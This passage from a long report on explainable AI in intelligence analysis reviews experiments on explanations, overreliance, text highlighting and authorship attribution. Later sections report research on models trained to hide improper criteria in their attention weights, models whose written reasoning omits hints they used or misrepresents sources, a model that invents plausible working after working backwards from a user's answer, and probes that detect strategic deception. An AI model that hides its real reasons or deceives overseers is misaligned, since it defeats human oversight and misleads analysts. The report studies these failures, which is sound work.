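That is still a sizeable effect, but with so few people the true value could plausibly lie anywhere between about 0.1 and 1.3.

The gain can't have come from insight into a model, because there was no model. The table didn't refer to particular cars, so it couldn't help anyone check the count either. Hood suggests that people who did better may have worked harder. Another possibility is that the six conflicting counts made analysts suspicious. Analysts who see estimates ranging from 4 to 26 have a good reason to count the cars carefully that they wouldn't have if they saw only the 4.

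The experiment also cannot show whether the table changed how much people relied on the advice. Hood measured reliance by how far each analyst's count was from the recommended one. The average distance was 5.01 with the table and 6.01 without it, and the difference was not significant. But this measure partly reflects accuracy. The advice was scattered around the true number, so even among analysts who ignored it, those who counted more accurately would tend to end up closer to the recommended count.

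The experiment had no group that worked without advice, so it is unclear whether the advice helped or did harm. It also could not test the main purpose of an explanation for an analyst looking at a possible launcher, which is to help tell a good answer from a bad one, because neither format contained any sign of when the advice was wrong.

### Contradictions in the results

Hood gives conflicting accounts of how much the analysts felt they relied on the system's advice. In the summary, Hood writes that people reported relying on the advice more when they had the fuller format. But the imagery analysts reported relying on it slightly less, averaging 3.35 on a seven-point scale against 3.72 for the simple format (p = 0.06). Hood's table of findings also lists this result as the opposite of what the hypothesis predicted.

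According to the same table of findings, analysts disliked the system less with the fuller format, but Hood concludes that they disliked it more. Hood's conclusion may well be correct. In the analysis behind the table, the fuller format increases reported reliance by 0.37, but average reported reliance is actually 0.37 lower with that format, which suggests that the analysis had the two formats reversed. If so, the table of statistics made analysts more accurate but also made them like the system less.

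### Letting people choose the format

For the second experiment, Hood recruited 124 current and former business analysts and editors at NGA. They counted spelling and grammar mistakes in short texts, again with random advice. Everyone learned about both formats. Half could choose between them, and about two-thirds of those chose the simple one. The other half had a format assigned to them at random. The appendix gives these average errors:

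| Format | Assigned | Chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Count only | 4.83 | 3.35 |
| Table of statistics | 3.04 | 3.46 |

(The averages for accuracy in Hood's main text, 3.90 and 3.30, are really those for reported reliance.)

People who had to use the simple format did worst, and the other three groups did about equally well. Choice had no significant effect overall (p = 0.15), and both groups that chose their format made slightly larger errors than the people who had to use the table. Hood therefore overstates the result in concluding that professionals are more accurate when they can choose, whichever format they pick.

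The groups also stopped being comparable during the experiment. Of the 62 people with a choice, 55 finished, but only 28 of the 62 without a choice did, leaving 14 in each of the two assigned groups. Those who stayed may have been unusually patient or careful. The difference in completion is the experiment's clearest result, and it matters to a service that wants analysts to keep using a tool, but it doesn't show that they would use the tool well.

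Hood also ran two experiments in which 260 online workers saw film posters and decided whether to produce the films. For some, the advice switched from words ("likely") during practice to numbers ("75-percent probability") during the task, or the reverse. People whom Hood had led to feel inexpert accepted more of the advice after a switch. The two phrases are consistent under ICD 203, which defines "likely" as 55 to 80 per cent. Switching between them could still affect how new analysts respond, even if the change seems harmless to a software designer.

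### Fraud analysts and placebo explanations

In effect, Hood gave the imagery analysts a placebo, an explanation that explained nothing. *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable Machine Learning* (Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues, 2022) compared placebos with real explanations. Three professional fraud analysts reviewed online purchases that a retailer's model had scored as neither clearly safe nor clearly fraudulent. Like the analyst in the launcher case, they had a score, a body of evidence and limited time.

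The fraud analysts could approve a purchase, decline it or pass it to a senior colleague. They judged 500 purchases under each of seven conditions. The real explanations came from three attribution methods, including LIME and a version of Shapley values, and listed the six details that had most affected the score. One placebo listed details picked at random, and the other listed irrelevant ones, such as the seconds on the time stamp.

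| What the analysts saw | Seconds per decision | Correct decisions | Attainable revenue lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase details only | 79 | 76.6% | 9.5% |
| Details and score | 51 | 82.2% | 8.9% |
| Details, score and real explanation | 58–67 | 80.9–83.2% | 9.7–11.6% |
| Details, score and random explanation | 56 | 82.7% | 9.0% |
| Details, score and irrelevant explanation | 62 | 81.2% | 9.7% |

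The score made the analysts faster and more accurate. Adding a real explanation slowed them down again without significantly improving their decisions, which were about as good with placebo explanations. Yet the analysts were certain of more of their decisions with real explanations (27 to 36 per cent) than with the score alone (24 per cent). They rated the placebos as poor information, but this had no visible effect on their decisions.

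The trial had only three participants, so it provides little evidence about how much individual analysts differ. All three also went through the stages in the same order, so practice may have hidden some benefit or harm.

An earlier trial had found that explanations improved accuracy. It involved the same three analysts and four of the same researchers. Amarasinghe and colleagues attribute the different results to the earlier trial's design. Half the purchases in that trial were fraudulent, although the real share was 15 per cent, and every mistake counted equally, regardless of how much it cost the retailer. An intelligence service could mislead itself in the same way if it tested heat maps on images half of which contained launchers, when launchers are rarer in practice.

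The 2026 audit of Shapley values by Oliveira e Silva and colleagues produced a similar result with more people. It covered 3,735 case reviews by 37 participants, five of whom were professional fraud analysts. None of the eight versions of Shapley values reliably improved accuracy over showing no explanation. Three raised the odds of a more confident answer by about half, and most of the others had smaller or uncertain effects. Accuracy depended far more on the model, and people were much less likely to be right when its score was badly wrong. Overreliance would produce this pattern, but some of those cases may also have been hard for everyone.

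### Screening medical images

Radiology is the closest parallel to searching satellite images, since radiologists also look for small, uncommon targets. One experiment in cancer detection complicates the case for giving analysts error rates. The Psychonomic Society's *Transparency in AI-assisted systems impacts human decisions* reports that people did worse at detecting cancer when they knew how accurate the AI was. They became more inclined to say that cancer was present, which the researchers attributed to over-reliance on the system. An analyst who reads that a launcher detector is "99.9 per cent accurate" could make the same mistake, even though only one in six of its alarms is real. The share of alarms that are real would be safer to display.

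Explanations have also helped. Genc, Ahsen and Zhang (2025), in *Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals’ comprehension*, had 4,302 online workers sort written radiology reports into normal and abnormal. Those who received explanations did better. The workers were lay people reading specialist text, so the explanations may have supplied knowledge they lacked. An experienced imagery analyst would gain less in this way.

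Results for clinicians are mixed. The review *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* describes a study in which explanations helped clinicians accept correct recommendations and reject incorrect ones. In other studies, clinicians relied on the AI too much, particularly when an explanation was very reassuring or time was short. Another review, *Trust and interaction design in AI-enabled systems*, reports that heat maps increased trust and reliance in complex visual tasks. Greater reliance is good only if the model is right. Some of the same research also found that explanations slowed people down.

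### What the combined studies show

Results vary so much between single trials that averages across many of them are more informative. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. It measured effects in Hedges' *g*, which is similar to Cohen's *d* but corrected for small samples. People with AI did considerably better than people alone (*g* = 0.64) but slightly worse than either people alone or AI alone, whichever was better (*g* = −0.23). Neither explanations nor displaying the AI's confidence made a significant difference.

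It mattered much more whether people or the AI were better at the task. When people were better, the combination outperformed both (*g* = 0.46), but when the AI was better, adding a person reduced its performance (*g* = −0.54). In one experiment, people identified birds correctly 81 per cent of the time and the AI 73 per cent, and together they reached 90 per cent. In the same experiment, people scored 55 per cent at detecting fake hotel reviews and the AI 73 per cent, but together they scored 69 per cent. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to overrule the machine.

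Human review should help most when people outperform the model, as human analysts outperformed Maven in the military tests of 2024. If NGA's models now match or exceed people, as the agency says, a reviewer could make the results worse by overruling correct detections. Human review may still be worthwhile for legal and accountability reasons, but a service could no longer assume that it improves accuracy.

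The experiments in this analysis predate today's models, and most gave participants little chance to learn. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025) re-examined the analysis's 74 papers and found that only ten included conditions in which people learned the correct answer after each case. When people had both explanations and this feedback, the human-AI combination tended to outperform the better of the human or the AI alone (*g* = 0.30). When they had explanations without feedback, the combination did clearly worse than the better of the two (*g* = −0.31).

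The evidence for a benefit from feedback is thin. It comes from 24 results, and the plausible range for the positive figure runs from −0.18 to 0.48. None of the experiments compared people with and without feedback on the same task, so something else about the studies could explain the difference. But the idea is reasonable, because someone who keeps finding out when the model was wrong can learn which explanations accompany its mistakes. In the experiment by Chandrasekaran and colleagues, online workers who practised predicting a model's answers also improved with feedback.

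A radiologist may see a biopsy result within days, but intelligence analysts often get no such feedback. Explanations do worst without it, according to the evidence that Berger and colleagues assembled.

A newer meta-analysis, *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (2026), separates the effect of the explanation from the effect of the advice. People did better with explained AI advice than with no help, but little better than with the advice alone, and the type of explanation made no significant difference. Studies with a higher risk of bias tended to report larger gains, so the true benefit may be even smaller.

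Research on automation has found more favourable results. *Psychophysiological markers of trust in automation* summarises a meta-analysis by Sargent and colleagues of 89 experiments on transparency, a broader idea that includes showing an operator what a system is doing or planning. Transparency improved speed, error rates and awareness of the situation, though people may have relied too much on the system when it was wrong. These results probably differ from those of the other meta-analyses partly because of what the researchers counted as transparency.

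### Why an explanation can increase overreliance

One reason is that people treat an explanation as a sign that the system is competent, whether or not they examine it. *AI interventions as hypothesis cues* adds that an explanation can steer the search for evidence. An analyst who reads that the vehicle has a launch tube will look for a tube and may overlook the logs, especially under time pressure.

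Fluent text may make overreliance worse. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), people relied on predictions more often when a language model explained them. Much of the increase was on wrong predictions, so their accuracy hardly changed. Analysts who ask a language model about another system's detections could face the same risk.

Checking also takes effort, and people may reasonably decide that it isn't worth it. Let *q* be the chance that an answer is wrong, *L* the cost of accepting a wrong answer and *c* the cost of checking. If a check always catches the error, it is worth making when:

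*qL* > *c*

Suppose that 10 per cent of a system's answers are wrong and that each accepted mistake adds 20 minutes to an analyst's later work. Checking an answer saves two minutes of that work on average. If the check takes five minutes, the analyst is better off accepting the answer. An explanation that cuts the check to one minute makes it worthwhile. But if the explanation merely convinces the analyst that 2 per cent of answers are wrong, a check seems to save only 24 seconds, and the analyst will skip even a one-minute check.

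In targeting, *L* may be the harm from a strike on a timber lorry, and someone other than the analyst bears most of it. A service therefore can't rely on an analyst's sense of what is worth checking.

Vasconcelos and colleagues tested this reasoning in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2023). Across five studies, 731 people tried to solve mazes with advice from a simulated AI. How often they accepted wrong advice depended on the difficulty of the maze, the difficulty of the explanation and the money at stake. Explanations reduced overreliance when they made checking the advice easy enough.

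Hood's car-counting task shows what such an explanation might look like. If the system counts four cars, four boxes drawn on the image would let an analyst see within seconds whether each contains a four-door sedan. A table of model statistics gives the analyst no way to check the count. Even with the boxes, the analyst would still have to search the rest of the image for cars the system missed. For a launcher, the explanation might be a line along the vehicle marked "19 metres", which an analyst can measure again. The line would help even if the detector had never used the length.

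Fraud attributions rarely make checking so easy. A bar chart may show that a delivery address raised the score, but the analyst still has to find out whether the address is suspicious. The fraud analysts told Amarasinghe and colleagues that they wanted more context, such as how the highlighted details compared with past decisions, and an interface that showed them the relevant information.

### Measures that reduce overreliance

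The simplest measure is to have people decide before they see the advice. *AI interventions as hypothesis cues* cites evidence that this can reduce overreliance. The analyst has to form a view from the image, and any disagreement with the model is then a reason to look again.

This is harder to arrange for detections, because the flag is often why the analyst is looking at the image. A service could hide the box and the score at first and mix unflagged images into the queue, so that an image's presence there would reveal less about whether the model had flagged it. The unflagged images would also supply part of the random sample needed to estimate how many launchers the model misses. But a team with 72 seconds for each decision could hardly judge every image twice, so the method suits the most important identifications.

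Showing people less of an explanation can also help. *From Text to Trust* (2025) describes research in which people saw only the parts of an explanation that matched their own reasons for a decision, and as a result accepted wrong advice less often. This might suit routine sorting, but it would need care in intelligence work, because an analyst with a mistaken theory also needs to see the evidence against it.

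The work of Berger and colleagues implies that the remedy is practice on cases with known answers. Since real outcomes arrive late or never, an intelligence service would have to collect old cases that it has since resolved and have analysts judge them using the detector's scores and explanations. The collection would over-represent cases that were easy to resolve, and it would become outdated as adversaries changed their equipment.

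*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) reports that the best form of support depends on the kind of decision, and recommends measuring whether people recover from the AI's errors as well as how confident they feel. An intelligence service could measure recovery by planting known false alarms in the queue and counting how many its analysts reject.

### How intelligence professionals gain and lose trust

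Experiments last about an hour, but an analyst may use the same tool for years. Dorton and Harper studied this longer-term use in *A Naturalistic Investigation of Trust, AI, and Intelligence Work* (2022). They asked intelligence professionals to describe real incidents in which they had gained or lost trust in an AI system, and identified the factors in each account.

Explainability and performance came up most often, and most incidents involved at least two factors. Trust also depended partly on who had built the system, who else used its results, and whether the eventual users had taken part in development. An experiment that changes only the explanation on a screen would miss these influences.

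These interviews are a good way to learn what matters to analysts, including reasons no accuracy test would detect for abandoning a tool. They can't show whether analysts' trust in a system was deserved. An analyst may remember a clear explanation as proof that the system was reliable, even though the explanation was unfaithful or the answer turned out to be wrong. People also tend to recall striking incidents better than the hundreds of routine detections they accepted without thinking.

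The experiments give another reason to be cautious about self-reports. The fraud analysts felt more confident with explanations but did not make better decisions, and they rated the placebo explanations as poor but did not act differently. So when intelligence professionals cite explainability as a reason for trusting a system, that is good evidence that explanations affect whether they adopt it. A service would have to compare their decisions with the truth to find out whether explanations also help them reject the system's mistakes.

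## Highlighted evidence in the sorting of documents and intercepts

Analysts can check a highlighted sentence more easily than a heat map, because they only have to read it. A service might collect 10,000 emails and telephone transcripts a day from people connected with an adversary's missile force. A model scores each one for relevance and lists the highest scores first. When the analyst opens a transcript that scored 0.92, they see the sentence "The long timber reaches the northern clearing on Thursday" highlighted. This sentence is a rationale, which is text selected or written as the reason for a model's decision.

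The highlight is useful if "timber" is a code word for a launcher, and also if the speakers really sell timber, because the analyst can then dismiss the transcript within seconds. But nobody can tell by reading the highlighted sentence whether it produced the score.

### Prototypes at an NSA laboratory

The agencies disclose little about the sorting tools they use, but the National Security Agency (NSA) publishes some of its research. Its Laboratory for Analytic Sciences, at North Carolina State University, has run an eight-week programme each summer since 2022 to design a "tailored daily report" for each analyst. Block, Bookner and colleagues interviewed analysts during the first programme for *Preliminary Perspectives on Information Passing in the Intelligence Community* (2023), and found that information often reaches them informally, through professional networks. An analyst can ask a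 colleague why a document matters, and may expect a ranking model to explain this too.

The programme's organisers, too, expect users to want reasons for recommendations, so they want to make recommendations easier to explain, according to *AI Collaboration & Partnership* (2025), an issue of the NSA's research journal, The Next Wave. They also want the system to learn from ratings and from how long an analyst spends on a document. These aims could conflict, because if highlights let analysts finish a useful document in half the time, the system might treat the shorter time as a sign of less interest.

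One prototype from the laboratory and its partners displays source documents beside an AI-written summary. It marks a statement green if it matches the source directly, purple if it matches in meaning and yellow if the software can't find a source for it. The software makes these comparisons after the model has written the summary. A green mark therefore shows that the source supports the statement, which matters more to an analyst checking facts, but not that the model took the statement from that passage.

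Researchers at the 2024 programme looked for citations that contradicted the summary they were meant to support. Such citations were rare. Requiring the system to cite more could increase their number, but it also reduced invented claims.

Errors in handling intercepted speech can arise before the sorting begins. According to a leaked NSA text, the agency's speech tools performed much worse on noisy radio recordings, and its Pashto and Farsi models had little training data. A highlight might therefore mark a word that nobody said, so the analyst has to check the recording. NC State's *How can A.I. Transform Voice Language Analysis?* (2024) notes that speech recognition has added tasks to language analysts' work.

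### Scoring words, and the dispute over attention

The simplest way to choose which words to highlight is occlusion, which deletes words from a text much as it covers pixels in an image. If the transcript scores 0.92 in full and 0.60 without "timber", that word's attribution is 0.32. If deleting "Thursday" lowers the score to 0.85, its attribution is 0.07. The software then colours the words with the highest attributions. Gradients and Shapley values also work on text, much as they do on images.

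Many language-processing networks appear to offer a shortcut. They contain an attention mechanism, which gives each word a weight *aᵢ* and combines the words' internal representations *hᵢ* into a weighted sum:

*h* = Σ *aᵢhᵢ*

The weights are positive and add up to 1, so they look like shares of importance. Developers get them without extra work.

Jain and Wallace (2019) disputed this reading in *Attention is not Explanation*. They found that attention weights often agreed poorly with gradients and with the effect of deleting words. They could also substitute very different weights and get almost the same answer. One reason is that each *hᵢ* contains information from neighbouring words. A large weight on "clearing" might therefore reflect the word "timber" earlier in the sentence.

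Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) replied in *Attention is not not Explanation* that a second possible explanation does not make the first one false. They also objected that Jain and Wallace had changed the weights for one document at a time while leaving the rest of the model unchanged. When Wiegreffe and Pinter trained whole models to produce different weights, alternative weights were harder to find. The original weights were also more useful than the alternatives to a second, simpler model, so they contained information about the task.

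*Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations* (Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues, 2020) showed that models can be trained to give almost no attention to certain words, such as those indicating gender, while still using them to reach an answer. A supplier could use this method to hide an improper criterion from an overseer. Large language models also have many attention mechanisms in each layer, so there is no single set of weights to display. A service can use attention to propose a highlight, but it should test the highlight against the model before showing it as the reason for a score.

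### Models that decide from a passage alone

A developer can instead build the highlight into the decision. In *Rationalizing Neural Predictions* (2016), Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola trained two networks together. The first reads the whole document and selects some of its words. The second receives only those words and makes the decision. Training penalises wrong answers, long selections and selections scattered across the text:

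penalty = error + *λ*₁ × (words selected) + *λ*₂ × (breaks in the selection)

The developer uses the constants *λ*₁ and *λ*₂ to set how strongly to favor short, continuous passages. If the first network selects only the timber sentence, the analyst knows that the second network received no other text.

However, the analyst doesn't know why the first network chose that sentence. Because the first network processes the whole transcript, it could classify the transcript itself and encode the result in its selection. For example, it might select a comma from every irrelevant transcript and a noun from every relevant one, so the second network would only have to distinguish commas from nouns. This resembles the deceptive text-sorting system that Jacovi and Goldberg imagined, except that training could produce it without anyone intending to deceive. Limiting the length of the passage also reduces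 accuracy when the evidence is spread across a long conversation.

### Reasons that a language model writes

A large language model can score the transcript, quote the timber sentence and write a paragraph about it. Software can easily check that the quotation appears in the document, which guards against made-up quotations. Showing that the quotation affected the score is much harder.

The Next Wave describes another prototype, which assigns security classifications to government documents. It splits a document into small units of content and searches the official guidance for rules relevant to each. A language model then writes out its reasoning, cites the relevant guidance and proposes a classification. The journal presents this as a way to trace the model's logic. A reviewer can check whether the cited rule exists and supports the classification, but the model might have reached the same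 answer without using the rule. That matters less here than in most sorting, because a classification is correct if the rule requires it, however the model reached it.

### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

Two standard scores measure whether a highlighted passage accounts for a model's output. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2020) introduced them in *ERASER*, a collection of tests for rationales. Let *F*(*x*) be the score for document *x* and let *r* be the highlighted passage:

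comprehensiveness = *F*(*x*) − *F*(*x* without *r*)

sufficiency = *F*(*x*) − *F*(*r* alone)

The full transcript scores 0.92. Without the timber sentence it scores 0.35, and that sentence alone scores 0.88. Comprehensiveness is 0.92 − 0.35 = 0.57, and sufficiency is 0.92 − 0.88 = 0.04. A faithful highlight should have high comprehensiveness, because removing the passage should lower the score a lot, and sufficiency near zero, because the passage alone should score almost as high as the full transcript. The timber sentence does well on both measures.

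Other highlights in a transcript with the same starting score could produce quite different results:

| Highlighted passage | Score without it | Score on it alone | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The only sentence about timber | 0.35 | 0.88 | 0.57 | 0.04 |
| One of two sentences about timber | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| "Thursday", which matters only alongside "timber" | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.57 | 0.52 |
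| A greeting | 0.91 | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.80 |

The greeting fails both tests. The second row is harder to interpret, because the low comprehensiveness could lead a tester to reject a good highlight. The model may well have used that sentence, but another one was enough to keep the score high without it. Testers should therefore look at both measures and compare them with those for random passages of the same length. The lengths should match because highlighting the entire document gives perfect sufficiency but explains nothing. Like deletion tests on images, both measures can also mislead because the altered input is unlike the text the model was trained on.

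### What highlights do for reviewers

Public research doesn't report how highlights affect intelligence analysts' speed or accuracy, so the nearest evidence comes from other kinds of reading. Ramírez, Baez and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding the Impact of Text Highlighting in Crowdsourcing Tasks*, had online workers classify texts with and without highlighted passages. Highlights reduced the workers' effort but did not improve their accuracy, and poor highlights could make them less accurate.

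Short excerpts can help people find more relevant documents when time is limited. In *Effective User Interaction for High-Recall Retrieval* (2018), Zhang, Abualsaud and colleagues gave 50 people an hour to find as many relevant documents as they could, a task modelled partly on legal document review. Participants found significantly more when the system showed them short excerpts instead of full documents. Like lawyers, analysts often need to decide only whether a document deserves a closer look, and an excerpt may be enough for that.

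The result for deception detection was less encouraging. In *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models*, Lai and Tan (2019) asked people to identify fake hotel reviews.

| What people saw | Correct judgments |
|---|---|
| The review only | About 51% |
| The review and the model's answer | About 62% |
| The review, the answer and a statement that the model was very accurate | About 75% |
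| (The model alone) | About 87% |

Highlighting words without showing the model's answer helped people only slightly. When the answer was also shown, the highlights had much the same effect as the statement about accuracy. This suggests that the highlights helped mainly by persuading people to follow the model, which was a good strategy because the model was far better at the task.

The score alone may provide much of the benefit, as it did for the fraud analysts. McDonald, Macdonald and Ounis (2020) studied people checking government documents for sensitive information before release, in *How the Accuracy and Confidence of Sensitivity Classification Affects Digital Sensitivity Review*. Predictions from a simulated classifier with 70 per cent balanced accuracy improved reviewers' own balanced accuracy by about 38 per cent in relative terms and their speed by about 72 per cent. (Balanced accuracy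 averages the success rates on sensitive and non-sensitive documents.)

### Text and documents that nobody reads

Highlights save time largely because people skip the rest, and the rest may change the meaning. Suppose the model highlights a sentence about timber, and the next line of the transcript is "No, not this week, the bridge is out". An analyst who reads only the highlighted sentence will report a movement that isn't happening. Even a faithful highlight, which accurately shows what the model relied on, wouldn't prevent this mistake, because it would leave the second line unmarked if the model ignored it. For a document that will support a finished report, the analyst has to read the whole conversation. An intelligence service could check whether analysts do so by planting transcripts in which an unmarked line reverses the meaning of the highlighted one.

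Documents with low scores are a greater problem, because no one sees their text or highlights. Suppose 100 of the day's 10,000 documents are relevant, and the analyst reads the top 500, which include 80 of the relevant ones. The other 20 are among the 9,500 unread documents. They might include the most valuable ones, for example if the unit has just replaced "timber" with "furniture". The model also gets no feedback on documents that no one opens, so it may continue to rank them low.

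People can badly misjudge how much they have missed. In a 1985 study by Blair and Maron, lawyers searched about 40,000 documents for a court case. They believed they had found at least 75 per cent of the relevant ones but had found only about 20 per cent. Modern ranking improves on the keyword searches they used, but analysts today, like those lawyers, don't know what is in the documents they haven't read.

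Legal reviewers now estimate how many relevant documents they have missed by reading a random sample of those they would otherwise discard. Imagery analysts can do the same with unflagged tiles. If an analyst reads 500 of the 9,500 documents and finds nothing relevant, as many as 3 in 500, or 0.6 per cent, could still plausibly be relevant, which is 57 documents. To be reasonably sure of having missed no more than 10, the analyst would have to read about 2,850 and find nothing relevant.

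People can miss relevant documents even when they read everything. Grossman and Cormack (2011) found that machine-assisted review of legal documents recovered 77 per cent of the relevant ones on average, against 59 per cent for people who read every document. For a service, the more realistic choice is how much of its analysts' time to spend on the documents the model scores lowest. A list of the words that generally raise or lower the model's scores would help to direct that time, because an analyst who knows the subject could notice that "furniture" is missing from it.

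### HIATUS and the evidence of authorship

Sorting can also mean deciding which documents come from the same writer. IARPA, the intelligence agencies' research body, launched a programme on this in September 2022 (ODNI, *IARPA Kicks off Research Into Linguistic Fingerprint Technology*, 2022). The programme is called HIATUS, short for Human Interpretable Attribution of Text Using Underlying Structure. According to a GSA page on the US government's identity-management site, its two questions are "Who is the author of this text?" and "What is the evidence of authorship?"

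HIATUS requires explanations. IARPA's *Intelligence Summary* describes a 45-month programme in which some systems identify who wrote a text and others disguise authorship. Independent testers set the two kinds against each other on hidden documents in several languages. The research teams, testers and government partners also agreed to devise a protocol for evaluating the explanations.

The best attribution models need explaining because they turn each text into a long list of numbers and compare the lists. Alshomary, Ri and colleagues (2024) translated these numbers into descriptions of style in *Latent Space Interpretation for Stylistic Analysis and Explainable Authorship Attribution*, a study that HIATUS helped to fund. They grouped writers whom the model treated as similar, had a language model describe each group's writing, and explained a new text using the descriptions of the groups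 closest to it. Four people tried to pick which of three documents had the same author as a fourth document. Their average accuracy rose from 57 to 77 per cent with the descriptions.

That gain counts only the cases in which the attribution model was right. In the fifth of cases where it was wrong, people also chose wrongly, with or without explanations. The study was small (40 tasks) and did not test whether the descriptions were faithful.

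Alshomary, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *IXAM*, then built an interactive tool that highlights examples of each feature, such as exclamations or expressions of doubt. Three graduate students used it on five tasks each. They judged the model's answers about as accurately as with the older descriptions, but were less confident when the model was wrong, which could reduce overreliance. All three had used the older method first, so practice may have contributed to these results. The developers warn that the tool's explanations may not be faithful, and propose testing them by editing the highlighted features to see whether the model's answer changes.

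Another approach, described in *Residualized Similarity for Faithfully Explainable Authorship Verification* (Zeng, Alipoormolabashi and colleagues, 2025), keeps part of the decision readable. A program counts grammatical features in two texts and scores their similarity from −1 to 1. A neural network then predicts how far this score is from the correct one, and the system adds the difference. The table gives the chance that each system scores a random same-author pair above a random different-author pair, where guessing would give 0.50.

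| Texts | Grammar features | Neural network (LUAR) | Combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit comments | 0.63 | 0.84 | 0.80 |
| Amazon reviews | 0.71 | 0.91 | 0.90 |
| Fan fiction | 0.69 | 0.89 | 0.87 |
| Russian comments | 0.65 | 0.74 | 0.76 |

The system also reports how much of each verdict the readable part accounts for. For a same-author verdict, with grammar score *s* and correction *c*, this is:

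(1 + *s*) / (1 + *s* + |*c*|)

With *s* = 0.2 and *c* = 0.5, the share is 1.2/1.7, or 71 per cent. Reporting this share is more candid than presenting a highlight as if it explained everything. But the figure can overstate the readable part's contribution. If the grammar score is −0.2, which points to different authors, and a correction of 0.8 reverses the verdict, the formula still gives the grammar a 50 per cent share. An overseer should also ask how often the network overturned the readable result.

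General-purpose language models have since changed the task. In *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 single texts with no list of suspects and no web access. The model named the writers of 55 per cent of about 15,000 confidential peer reviews. On public texts, it was right 87 per cent of the time when it reported at least 25 per cent confidence. It did much worse on people who had published little, as may be true of many intelligence targets. The model quotes evidence for each answer, so an analyst can now easily get something that looks like the explained attribution IARPA wanted.

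### Whether the stated reasons are the real ones

*Position* (2026), a paper on making language models more consistent, describes how researchers can test a model's stated reason for an answer. They edit the input to alter the factor that the model called decisive, then check whether the answer changes as the explanation implies.

Desai and colleagues ran a similar test with dates. When Claude Opus 5.5 explained why a text was entirely human work, it argued in 9.5 per cent of cases that a date showed the text to be older than language models. The researchers changed every year in 190 dated documents to 2026. The model changed at most four of its 190 verdicts on who had written the prose, and at most four on who had supplied the ideas, no more than when the same prompt was run twice. The date was therefore seldom decisive, though it may have been one of several sufficient reasons, like the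 second sentence about timber. The open-weight model DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, by contrast, changed 30 of its verdicts about ideas.

A reason that doesn't determine a model's answer can still be a useful sign that the answer may be wrong. On texts with human ideas and AI-written prose, Opus 5.5 judged the prose correctly 80 per cent of the time overall, but only 35 per cent when it used the argument from dates. An analyst who knew this could discount those verdicts.

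The opposite test adds a cue and checks whether the model mentions it. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) summarises experiments in which models often followed a hint in the prompt without acknowledging it in their written reasoning. In one of these, Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints it used about 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek R1 about 39 per cent. In document sorting, the hint might be a colleague's note that a transcript "looks important". The model could raise the transcript's score because of the note but quote the timber sentence as its reason.

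*Legibility is Not Interpretability* summarises other work which found that written reasoning is more trustworthy when the model needs it to solve the problem. A model that must combine five messages to work out a delivery date may depend on its written steps. Most sorting is easier, such as judging one short transcript, and the written reasoning may be less trustworthy there because models can keep writing it long after they have settled on an answer.

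A model's reasoning can also sound responsible while its output misleads. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) examined how older models handled source texts that conflicted with what they had learned. In 65 per cent of Claude Sonnet's reasoning traces, the model argued that the source was misinformation and then misrepresented it. GPT-4o mostly misrepresented the source without mentioning the conflict, while DeepSeek-V3 usually reported it correctly. An analyst studying propaganda needs to know what it claims, even if it is false. Someone who read only Claude's reasoning, and not the original instruction, might see nothing wrong.

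Developers can train models to pass such tests, but the thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) warns that gains on one measure of faithfulness may not carry over to others. An agency buying a model should therefore test it in a way the supplier didn't train for.

### Reading the model's internal activity

A model's explanation of its own reasoning can be wrong, so some researchers examine the numbers inside the network instead. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic traced the steps by which Claude 3.5 Haiku reached its answers. When a user suggested an answer to a hard calculation, the model wrote out working that a reader could easily have believed was independent, but the trace showed that it had worked backwards from the user's answer. The method gave satisfying insight for only about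 a quarter of the prompts the researchers tried, and each trace took experts considerable effort.

A probe is quicker: it is a simple formula, trained on labelled examples, that estimates whether some condition holds from a weighted sum of the network's internal numbers. In *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes*, Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) trained one to recognise dishonest answers from a Llama model. When set to flag 1 per cent of ordinary conversations, it caught 95 to 99 per cent of the deceptive answers in their tests, but they still considered it inadequate as a robust defence. These figures can't be applied directly to sorting, because a model that gives the wrong reason for a document's score may not be engaged in the kind of deception the probe was trained to detect.

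The Next Wave reports related early tests by NSA researchers and their partners, in which patterns in a model's internal activity showed that it was treating its input as unexpected or unlike its training data. The researchers hope eventually to tell the analyst what caused this. A warning that the input is unfamiliar could be valuable for a transcript full of new code words, and software could compute it for all 10,000 documents, including those that no analyst will open.

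Internal methods require access to the network itself, which suppliers of the most capable models seldom give. Anyone who can submit text to the model can still measure comprehensiveness and sufficiency with two extra runs per document. That takes a lot of computation for a whole day's collection but very little for the one transcript that an analyst intends to cite.

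## Conflict forecasts: readable models and counterfactuals

An intelligence service that sorts transcripts with a large language model has to test the model's stated reasons, because nobody can read the model itself. Forecasters of political violence can choose a model simple enough to read. Their data come as tables, with a row for each country and month and a column for each indicator, and simple models often do well on tables. Forecasters also have a greater need for reasons, because an analyst can check a judgment about a transcript by rereading it but can't check a forecast against events that haven't happened yet.

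Intelligence agencies disclose little about their forecasting models. The main public example of a conflict forecasting system is the Violence & Impacts Early-Warning System (VIEWS), run by the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO) and Uppsala University. According to PRIO's *VIEWS-PIN* (2026), a report to one of the system's funders, the British, German and Canadian governments use the forecasts for internal planning, though PRIO seldom learns how the forecasts affect decisions.

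### What goes in and what comes out

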